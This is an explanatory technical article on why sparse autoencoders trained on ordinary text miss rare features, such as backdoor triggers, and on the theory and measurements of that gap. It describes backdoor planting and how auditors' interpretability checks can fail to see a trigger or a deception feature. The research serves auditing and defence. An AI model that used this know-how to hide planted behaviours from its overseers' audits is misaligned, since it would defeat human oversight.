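# Rare and backdoor features missed by sparse dictionaries trained on typical data

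## How sparse dictionaries work and what it means to miss a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or sparse dictionary, is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long fixed list, and researchers then try to work out what each pattern stands for. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer language model, using lists of 512 to 131,072 patterns. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using lists of up to about 34 million. The SAE's training text is normally broad, close to the mixture that the language model learned from. Something that hardly ever appears in that text, such as a secret phrase that triggers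 a planted behaviour, may get no entry in the list.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called the activation, which is often a few thousand numbers long. A feature here means a direction in activation space that the network itself uses to represent some property of the text, such as that the passage is in French or that a date has just appeared. When the property is present, the activation has a large component along that direction.

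Networks seem to use far more features than their activations have dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes models that represent more than fifty thousand tokens, plus any number of abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition* using networks small enough to inspect. They gave a network two dimensions in which to store five features. When all five were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was active only rarely, it stored extra features in directions that were not at right angles. This overlap makes one feature look like a faint version of another, but features rarely interfere if they are rarely active at the same time.

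Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE is meant to separate the features that share neurons in this way.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary size. A latent has two parts. Its encoder weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ decide whether it fires on an activation $x$, and how strongly:

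$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Its decoder direction $d_i$ is the vector that it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. With a constant offset $b$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over the training tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| \,\right]$$

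The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. The second penalizes every unit of latent activity, which pushes the dictionary to explain each token with few latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Neither term measures whether latents are readable, so it is an empirical finding that they often are. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

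Three variants recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents down:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the version above: negative values become zero and the loss charges for the rest.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each token, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU lets a latent fire only above a threshold that it learns, and charges for the number of active latents, whatever their strength.

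### One token through a toy dictionary

In this example, each activation has three numbers and the dictionary has four latents. For simplicity, each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, every encoder bias is −0.2, and the offset $b$ is zero. The token "Paris" has the activation (2.0, 1.5, 0.1).

| Latent | Direction | Before the cut at zero | Fires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | (1, 0, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
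| France | (0, 1, 0) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| cooking | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 0 |
| legal text | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2.6 | 0 |

Two latents fire, and the reconstruction is (1.8, 1.3, 0). The error is (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), with a squared size of 0.09. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.31, so the loss on this token is 0.40. The list of active latents is "city, France", which is a fair description of "Paris".

Now suppose the network stores a fifth feature, for a secret phrase, along (0, 0, −1), opposite to cooking. (Elhage and colleagues found such opposed pairs of features in their toy networks.) If the phrase has just occurred and the feature is active at strength 1.5, the activation becomes (2.0, 1.5, −1.4). The cooking latent falls further below zero, and the other three do not change. The reader still sees "city, France", at the same strengths. The squared error, however, rises from 0.09 to 2.04.

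The dictionary misses the secret feature differently if the feature partly overlaps with France. If the feature's direction is changed to (0, 0.6, −0.8), the activation becomes (2.0, 2.4, −1.1), and the France latent fires at 2.2 instead of 1.3. Part of the secret feature's signal is now in the reconstruction, mislabeled as France, and the rest stays in the error.

### Rare features, backdoors and the auditor

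The firing frequency of a feature or a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. Very low frequencies are normal even for features that represent things a language model knows well. Elhage and colleagues point out that models can identify some of their paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has been trained to show only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes the standard method, in which an attacker inserts the trigger into some of the training inputs and replaces their correct outputs with the one the attacker wants. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies language models with a harmless backdoor that makes them continue an English prompt in French once the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat"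 appear. Triggered examples made up roughly 0.02% of the ordinary data used to train the paper's SAEs, and about 1% of an enriched version. If the feature for the trigger is active only on the trigger's tokens, it fires on an even smaller share of all tokens.

An incomplete list of features cannot support claims of the form "no mechanism in this network does X". Elhage and colleagues wanted a full list because it would support such claims and would also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls the same ambition "enumerative safety". Even a complete list would need careful use. A model that understands the world will have features for deception even if it is not deceptive, so a claim of this kind would have to be about what those features do.

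The gap matters most when there are few alternatives to SAEs. An auditor who already suspects a concept, and has labelled examples of it, can train a supervised probe, a simple classifier on the raw activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple methods of this kind, and argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. An undiscovered backdoor is such a concept, and an auditor looking for it has no triggered examples to train a probe on. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) advises, on practical grounds, against basing any automated decision directly on whether a latent fires.

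### Five ways to miss a feature

A dictionary can only miss a feature that the network represents. Some of the small networks in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) barely represented some features, and no dictionary could recover those. Showing that a dictionary missed a feature therefore requires independent evidence that the network uses it, either from the network's behaviour or from a supervised probe on its activations. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but its largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. A dictionary can miss a feature in five ways, which require different tests.

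The plainest way to miss a feature is for no latent to respond to it, as with the secret phrase stored opposite to cooking. To test for this, researchers run inputs with and without the feature through the encoder and score every latent on how well its firing separates them. Antoun and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 only when a latent fires on all the triggered prompts and none of the controls. Their controls include ordinary translation requests, because a latent for French would otherwise pass as a latent for the trigger. If even the best latent scores badly, no latent tracks the feature on its own. A high score shows only that a latent detects the feature, and many of their best detectors had little effect on the language switch when removed. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), suspects that dictionaries commonly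 miss features in this way. A dictionary with some 13 million working latents had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model could also discuss individual coffee shops and street corners, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features again, each correspondingly rarer.

Alternatively, a broader latent absorbs the feature, as France did in the tilted version of the toy. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) isolated the effect with one latent and two features, the second of which occurred only alongside the first, in a fifth of the cases. The latent should have tracked only the first feature, but it also learned a component of the second, about a quarter as large, because the blend has a lower squared error. A latent that blends in a trigger feature this way fires on every triggered input and on many others. Another test for hedging is to add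 latents, continue training, and check whether the old decoder directions shift along the new ones. In dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, the shift shrank with size but never reached zero.

Researchers call that effect hedging, and use "absorption" for nearly the reverse, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent that seemed to mark words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead and carried the spelling information. When they removed the spelling direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes the typical result as a latent that works on 95% of cases and fails on an arbitrary 5%. An auditor monitoring a general latent,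 perhaps one for deception, could therefore miss an unusual case because a narrow, unmonitored latent fires instead.

A feature may also be split across several latents, none of which represents the whole feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which can split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for the general category. Larger dictionaries make this more likely. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers can test for splitting by training a classifier on the best single latent, then the best two, then the best three, and checking for a jump in accuracy. Chanin and colleagues saw such a jump for words starting with L, where one latent responded to the capital and another to the lower-case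 letter. That split was easy to spot, but a trigger spread thinly over a dozen latents, each of which also responds to something common, would be much harder to notice in a list of latents.

A feature can also be missed because nobody identifies the latent that responds to it. Training produces numbered latents, which researchers then label, mostly by having a language model look at the texts on which each latent fires most strongly. When Anthropic's team searched for the latent that responded to the largest share of passages about transport infrastructure, the search returned one that was labelled "unknown" and that they found hard to interpret. Rare features should be especially prone to this, since a sample of ordinary text may contain no triggered examples for the labeller to see. The F1 test gives the opposite result here to the one it gives for a plain miss, because some latent separates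 triggered from ordinary inputs very well, even though the trigger isn't in its label.

Finally, the signal may stay in the reconstruction error. This often happens when the dictionary misses the feature entirely, as in the toy example, but it can also happen when some latents capture only part of the feature. A supervised probe trained on the error vector would reveal the signal. Without labels, the evidence is less direct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the original activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, which would be odd if the error were only noise. They then trained new SAEs separately on the linearly predictable part of the error and on the remainder. The predictable part gave more interpretable latents, which is consistent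 with it containing features the dictionary had not learned. The experiment does not show which features those are, or whether any of them is rare in the sense that matters for a backdoor.

### What survives without a latent

A reconstruction may still carry information about a feature that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify without a latent for the city itself. Researchers can check this for any concept with labelled examples by training a probe on the reconstruction. For a backdoor, they can check more directly by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the trigger still works. Antoun and colleagues ran this check before trusting any experiment in which they switched latents off, and discarded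 dictionaries whose reconstruction alone lowered the rate of language switching below 50%.

Conversely, a good overall reconstruction does not show that the features have latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features with firing frequencies from about 0.0003% to 6%, and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on them. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

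## Theory: why minimising average error neglects rare features

Training a dictionary to minimise average error can leave out a rare feature for two reasons. The dictionary may have too few latents to represent every feature, in which case the loss is lowest when the latents represent the common ones. Or a latent may be available, but it moves towards the rare feature too slowly to represent it before training ends. A larger dictionary helps with the first problem, and longer training helps with the second.

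### What a dedicated latent saves

Take one feature in isolation. It is active on a share $p$ of tokens, always at strength $a$, and no other feature overlaps with its direction. If the dictionary has no latent for it, each of those tokens carries a squared error of $a^2$. If a dedicated latent points in exactly the right direction and fires at strength $f$, the loss on each of those tokens is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

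This is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The latent fires slightly too weakly, because the L1 penalty charges for strength. The loss that remains is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Subtracting it from $a^2$ and averaging over all tokens gives the expected saving:

$$p\left(a^2 - \lambda a + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

The formula holds when $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. A weaker feature is not worth a latent at any frequency.

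The secret phrase in the toy example had strength 1.5, with $\lambda = 0.1$. A dedicated latent would reduce the loss by 2.10, from 2.25, on each token where the feature is active. If that is one token in ten million, the average reduction is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, which is tiny but still positive. The sparsity penalty does not outweigh the benefit of a rare latent, because it applies only when the latent fires and so also shrinks with $p$. With unlimited latents and perfect training, every isolated feature stronger than $\lambda/2$ would get its own latent, however rare it was. With JumpReLU's fixed penalty for each active latent, the average reduction is $p(a^2 - \lambda)$, which is also proportional to $p$.

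A theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It assumes that there are at least as many latents as features and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. As the features become extremely sparse, a dictionary that recovers all of them exactly becomes one of the minimizers of the loss, again because such features almost never occur together. So if there are enough latents, having all features be rare is harmless and even helpful. However, the theorem describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find.

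### Sharing out too few latents

Dictionaries for language models probably never have enough latents to cover every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recommend training dictionaries with only 4,096 latents on the 16,384 known features in *SynthSAEBench*, their benchmark of artificial activations, because they believe real dictionaries also have fewer latents than there are features.

With $N$ latents and more than $N$ features, the loss is lowest when the latents go to the features with the largest values of $p_i(a_i - \lambda/2)^2$. If all features are equally strong, those are the $N$ commonest. Suppose also that frequencies follow Zipf's law, the pattern in word counts where the item of rank $r$ has a frequency proportional to $1/r$. Writing $p_r = C/r$, the rarest feature to get a latent has frequency

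$$p_{\text{cutoff}} = \frac{C}{N}$$

If the most common feature is active on a tenth of tokens, then $C = 0.1$. A dictionary of 16,384 latents would learn features only down to a frequency of about six tokens in a million, and a dictionary of a million latents would learn them down to one token in ten million. Learning a feature active on one token in ten billion would require a billion latents.

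These figures are an illustration, and they rest on strong assumptions:

- All features are equally strong whenever they are active.
- Frequencies follow $1/r$ all the way down to the rarest feature.
- Feature directions do not overlap, and each latent serves a single feature.
- One latent is enough to reconstruct a feature.
- Training finds the best allocation.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a more general version of the argument. The expected loss is $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains when it is active. For simple on-off features, the best dictionary with $N$ latents again gives one to each of the $N$ most common features. If frequency falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total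 loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which matches the power-law improvement seen when real dictionaries are enlarged. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping directions violate their assumptions, but measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries do show a frequency threshold of roughly the predicted kind.

The exact exponent is less certain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two dictionaries by firing frequency. Both came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of about 32,000. If latents matched features one to one, and the pattern continued to the rarest features, a tenfold larger dictionary would lower the cutoff only by a factor of about four to five and a half. Neither assumption is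 safe, because absorption changes how often latents fire and the count leaves out features that have no latents.

### Common features that take many latents

An SAE could also use many latents for one common feature, leaving fewer for rare ones. Some features vary along several dimensions, and Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. When they trained small SAEs on points spread around a circle, adding latents kept lowering the loss because each could cover a shorter arc. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. If a common feature has this shape, giving it a fiftieth latent may reduce the loss more than giving a rare feature its first.

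In their model, the loss on such a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In their simulation, where only the most common feature behaves like this and all others are simple, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries have this problem, but several of their observations suggest that they may not. When they let the strength of the artificial features vary, as they think it does for real features, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. Dictionaries that use many latents to cover a common feature should also contain many near-duplicate decoder directions, but Gemma Scope dictionaries have few. In one dictionary whose near-duplicates they examined closely,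 one member of each pair was dead. The frequency slopes may also be evidence against the problem. Michaud and colleagues read them as an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 would make $\alpha$ negative and rule out the problem.

### Rare features learn slowly

So far, training has been assumed to find the best dictionary. Now suppose that a latent already fires on exactly the right tokens at strength $a$, but that its decoder direction $d$ is still some way from the feature's true direction $d^*$. The gradient of half the average squared error is

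$$p\,a^2\,(d - d^*)$$

Only the fraction $p$ of tokens where the feature is active contributes to the gradient, so averaging over all tokens scales it by $p$. The same error in direction therefore produces a much smaller correction for a rare feature than for a common one.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, extend this to a whole dictionary. In their model each latent is either on or off, and the method infers the probability that it is on. Let $\rho_i$ be that probability for latent $i$, averaged over a batch of training data. Let $E$ be the matrix of second moments, which records how often each pair of latents is on together and has the $\rho_i$ on its diagonal. If $\Phi$ is the matrix of decoder directions and $\Phi^*$ is the best one for the batch, their Theorem 4.2 compares two kinds of training, with learning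 rate $\eta$:

$$\text{ordinary gradient:}\quad \dot\Phi = -\eta\,(\Phi - \Phi^*)\,E$$

$$\text{natural gradient:}\quad \dot\Phi = -\eta\,(\Phi - \Phi^*)$$

Under the ordinary gradient, the error along each eigenvector of $E$ shrinks at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue. The ratio of the slowest direction's convergence time to the fastest's is therefore the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. This ratio is at least $\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}$, because every diagonal entry of $E$ lies between those two eigenvalues. The natural gradient multiplies the update by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would alter the model's predicted distribution. Changing a rarely used decoder direction has little effect on that distribution, so multiplying by the inverse enlarges its updates. In the theorem, this cancels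 $E$ completely, and all errors shrink at the same rate.

The theorem proves exact cancellation only for a single batch, with the inferred activities held fixed while the decoder changes. It also assumes that the second moments under the model's prior equal those inferred from the data, which may not hold in real training. A further result shows that if the two second-moment matrices agree to within a fraction $\epsilon$, every direction keeps at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the full rate. Vafaii and colleagues based a training method, BeFOND, on this idea, and it recovered rare features well in artificial data.

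Most SAEs train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. For a latent with frequency $\rho$, this size is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$, because Adam averages squared gradients and then takes a root. The average gradient is proportional to $\rho$, so after the division the latent learns at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$. Adam therefore only partly closes the gap in learning speed between rare and common latents. Vafaii and colleagues prove this for an idealized case in which Adam's divisor stays fixed and the latents already have the correct activities.

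| Update rule | Slowest direction, relative to fastest | Frequencies of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | at least $\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}$ | 100,000 times as long |
| Idealized Adam | at least $\sqrt{\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}}$ | about 316 times as long |
| Natural gradient, matched moments | 1 | equally long |

The smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, which contain about 40 million instances of a feature with frequency $10^{-2}$ but only about 400 of one with frequency $10^{-7}$. If the more common feature's latent settles within a million tokens, then at the minimum ratios in the table, the rarer feature's latent would need 100 billion tokens under the ordinary gradient, 25 times as many as were used. Under idealized Adam it would need about 316 million, well below the 4 billion used. Slow learning may therefore be a smaller obstacle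 for Adam-trained dictionaries than the frequency ratio of 100,000 suggests.

However, the Adam figure is unreliable for the rarest features. In batches of 1,024 tokens, a feature with frequency $10^{-7}$ appears about once in 9,800 batches. Adam's running average of squared gradients usually keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, so the contribution from one appearance has almost vanished by the next. Treating Adam's divisor as fixed is therefore a poor approximation, and the real gap could be larger or smaller.

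The same pattern appears in language-model training. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that under gradient descent the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones, and that this problem is smaller with Adam. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analysed a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. The curvature of its loss in each direction equals a word's frequency, much as $\rho_i$ sets the rate for an isolated latent. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of gradient descent steps needed for a small error grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. For sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, it grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. These predictions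 held up well on real web text. The agreement with the square root for SAEs is encouraging, but predicting words is an easier problem because the model receives the previous word as input, whereas an SAE must learn to detect which tokens contain a feature.

### Strong features and overlapping features

A strong feature can make up for being rare. The reduction in loss from learning a feature and the decoder gradient both depend on the square of the feature's strength, so if the penalty is small, a feature ten times as strong reduces the average loss as much as one that is a hundred times as common. A dictionary could therefore still learn a moderately rare feature if its activations are unusually large. A feature 100,000 times as rare as another would have to be about 316 times as strong to make up the difference.

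Overlap between features is a more serious problem for the simple derivation. A common feature's latent can reconstruct part of a rare feature, as in the tilted version of the toy example, where the secret feature had a cosine of 0.6 with the France latent. On tokens where the secret feature occurs without France, the France latent could save up to 0.72 of the 2.10 that a dedicated latent would save. The dedicated latent then saves about a third less, so it ranks lower when latents are scarce.

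Overlap also makes latents fire when they shouldn't, and here rarity hurts even if there are latents to spare. Suppose a latent for the rare feature also fires wrongly on a share $q$ of tokens, because a common feature partly resembles the rare one. If each wrong firing adds an average loss of $\ell$, the net saving becomes

$$p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 - q\,\ell$$

The frequency $p$ no longer multiplies every term, so it can determine whether the latent lowers the loss. In the toy example, a wrong firing at strength 0.3 on a well-reconstructed token adds $0.3^2 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ to the loss, while a correct firing lowers it by 2.10. The latent therefore helps only if it has fewer than about 18 wrong firings for every correct one. This is easy to achieve for a feature active on 1% of tokens, but for a feature with frequency $10^{-7}$, wrong firings on just two tokens in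 a million would cancel the benefit. Raising the encoder's threshold can reduce wrong firings, but the latent then misses weaker instances of the feature.

Better training cannot remove all of these errors, because a standard encoder is too simple. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn looks the same. They prove that, in their on-off model with random noise, no encoder that relies on a single weighted sum per latent can give the correct probability for a feature that partly overlaps with another. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, but not TopK, where a latent's firing depends on the values of all the others.

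A more powerful encoder does not necessarily solve the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. In their main tests, these SAEs used the noise from overlapping features to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

Features that tend to occur together further complicate the analysis. In *SynthSAEBench*, about two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies where a specific feature can be active only if a general one is. The general latent can absorb part of the specific feature through hedging, but probably very little if the specific feature is very rare. If the specific feature accompanies one in 10,000 instances of the general one, and the general latent always fires at the same strength, the best compromise direction includes only about a ten-thousandth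 of the specific feature. Nearly all of the specific feature's signal stays in the reconstruction error, unless the two directions overlap.

### What recovery guarantees require

A recovery guarantee is a theorem stating that an algorithm will find all the features in data of a certain kind. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) say they give the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. Their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent fires at a chosen frequency. They prove that a simplified version finds every feature under certain conditions. One condition, "feature balance", is that no feature is rarer than the most common one by more than a factor that grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. The proof tracks how far a latent's weights point towards its own feature and how far they point elsewhere.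 At each step, the part that points elsewhere is multiplied by the ratio of the most common feature's frequency to that of the latent's own feature, so a large ratio lets the error grow.

The condition is asymptotic, so no particular ratio breaks it, but experiments give some idea of the scale. Chen and colleagues trained 1,024 latents on artificial data with 384 features, half of them rarer than the rest. When all latents had the same target frequency, recovery dropped sharply once the rarer features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A shortage of latents cannot explain the drop, since there were more latents than features. When groups of latents had different targets, the algorithm still found a good share of the rarer features at ratios below 0.1, though these ratios were still very far from $10^{-5}$.

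Strength matters in their theorem too, since the number of latents that guarantees recovery of a feature falls exponentially as the feature's typical strength rises. The theorem assumes random feature directions and latents that learn independently of one another. The experiments needed far fewer latents than the theorem requires.

An older guarantee allows frequencies to differ widely and shows what this costs in data. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, studied two classical algorithms that predate SAEs. These alternate between working out which dictionary entries are active and improving the entries. If $\pi_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest feature, $K$ the number of features and $\delta$ the permitted error, each round needs a fresh sample of about

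$$\frac{\log K}{\pi_{\min}^{3}\,\delta^{2}}$$

At a frequency of $10^{-7}$, the first factor in the denominator alone gives $10^{21}$ examples. Ruetz and Schnass consider their bound too pessimistic and expect the dependence to be closer to $\pi_{\min}^{-3/2}$. That would still give about 32 billion examples per round, before including the terms for accuracy and dictionary size. These amounts would be sufficient for a guarantee, but an algorithm may succeed with far fewer examples.

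Their theorem also assumes that the dictionary has one entry for each true feature, and that either every entry starts close to its own feature or no two entries point mainly at the same one. These assumptions exclude both a shortage of latents and the difficulty of getting a latent to respond to a rare feature in the first place.

Researchers also do not yet know whether trained SAEs meet the more basic conditions for recovery. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the activations determine the active features uniquely only if the dictionary meets certain conditions, for example that no two of its directions are too similar. The usual encoder also seems too simple to reach the solutions for which guarantees exist.

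### More tokens or more latents

Once the latents have settled on the features that reduce average error the most, further training on the same mixture of text does not make the dictionary learn the rest. Longer training helps only when a latent is still moving towards a rare feature.

Adding latents relieves the shortage, but each new latent has fewer examples to learn from. In the illustration with $C = 0.1$, the rarest feature covered by a dictionary of 16,384 latents would appear about 24,000 times in 4 billion training tokens. The largest Gemma Scope dictionaries that Vafaii and colleagues evaluated have 524,288 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. Their rarest covered feature would appear only about 1,500 times, because the number of latents rose 32-fold while the text only doubled. To keep the number of examples constant, the training text would have to grow in proportion to the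 dictionary. Choosing text in which the feature is more common avoids this trade-off, since a higher $p$ makes a dedicated latent more valuable and speeds up its learning.

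## Concept frequency and dictionary size in trained dictionaries

If the allocation argument is right about how training distributes latents, the frequency of the rarest feature with its own latent should be inversely proportional to the number of latents. Templeton and colleagues measured a similar quantity in the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the results fit the prediction fairly well. However, the measurement covers only an 11-fold range of dictionary sizes, and other studies suggest that many of the latents in a larger dictionary do not represent rare features.

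### Counting concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

The three dictionaries have 1,048,576 (1M), 4,194,304 (4M) and 33,554,432 (34M) latents and reconstruct activations from the model's middle layer. To decide whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, the team gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. A language model then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to. A human rater counted the concept as present if at least one explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. The explanation "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have failed, but would just have passed with "especially" in place of "such as".

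The figure of about 60% for London's boroughs comes from this survey. The model could also name tens of streets in many of them.

To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other meanings and a wide spread of frequencies. They estimated each frequency by searching text similar to the dictionaries' training data for the name with a space on either side. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had latents, while those that appeared rarely or not at all had none. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency threshold for having a latent was similar in all four categories.

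For each dictionary, they located the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent. It was always slightly below one over the number of alive latents:

| Dictionary | Alive latents | One over alive latents, as mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | about 1.0 million | 970 |
| 4M | about 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34M | about 12 million | 85 |

Rescaling the frequencies by the number of alive latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide. Each curve was S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of frequency.

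### How well this fits the 1/N prediction

The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the number of latents, as the theory predicts for features that follow Zipf's law. It falls faster than the slopes of the Gemma Scope firing frequencies suggest, since with those slopes 11 times as many alive latents would lower the threshold only four- to sixfold. However, three dictionaries are too few to estimate the exponent precisely, and the Gemma Scope figures come from a different model and describe latents instead of named concepts.

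The constant is harder to compare because the theory uses the share of tokens on which a feature is active, whereas Templeton and colleagues counted appearances of a name. The feature's true frequency is probably higher than that count, since a latent for a country often fires while a text describes the country, even where the name is absent. The search also misses names followed by a comma or full stop.

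The curve is S-shaped, so some concepts above the threshold have no latent and some below it have one. The derivation gives a sharp cutoff only because it assumes all features are equally strong. Differences in strength would blur the cutoff, as would errors in the frequency counts and the ratings.

The measurement also doesn't show why rare concepts lack latents. Templeton and colleagues set the 34M dictionary's training length with a scaling analysis in which the best number of latents grows only somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, so a larger dictionary is also trained on more examples of each rare concept. The frequency threshold would then fall with dictionary size in much the same way whether the cause was too few examples or too few latents. Most of the 34M dictionary's latents were unused, so having too few latents was probably not the only cause.

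Templeton and colleagues warn about another ambiguity. They trained the dictionaries on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so a concept that was rare for the dictionary was also rare for the model. A missing latent might mean that the dictionary saw too few examples, or that the model never formed a distinct feature. The model's ability to list the boroughs is some evidence against the second explanation, but a model might be able to list a name without having a separate direction for it in its middle layer. A backdoor trigger's frequency can differ enormously between the two datasets, because an attacker can repeat it many times in the model's training data, while the dictionary's training text may not contain it at all. The concept study gives no estimate for that situation.

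The method could undercount or overcount the concepts that have latents. It would miss a latent that ranked sixth on the prompt or had a poor explanation. Several general latents can also identify a concept together, as in the New York City example, so the 60% figure for boroughs understates how much information the dictionary keeps. But the method also counted a latent for only part of a concept as a success, and it did not require the latent to fire on other mentions of the concept.

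### The cost of a once-per-billion concept

Templeton and colleagues extrapolate from the threshold that finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take on the order of a billion alive latents. Each latent needs an encoder weight and a decoder weight for every dimension of the activation, plus a bias. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but if its activations had 4,096 dimensions, the dictionary would have

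$$10^9 \times (2 \times 4{,}096 + 1) \approx 8.2 \times 10^{12}$$

parameters. That is about 8 trillion, or 16 terabytes at two bytes each, for a single layer. If only 35% of the latents stayed alive, as in the 34M dictionary, the total would rise to about 23 trillion.

Training would be a bigger obstacle than storage. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training tokens. If each feature must appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the tokens needed also grow in proportion to the latents, so compute grows with the square of the number of latents. An 85-fold increase, from 12 million alive latents to a billion, would therefore multiply compute by about 7,000. More efficient training could lower that figure.

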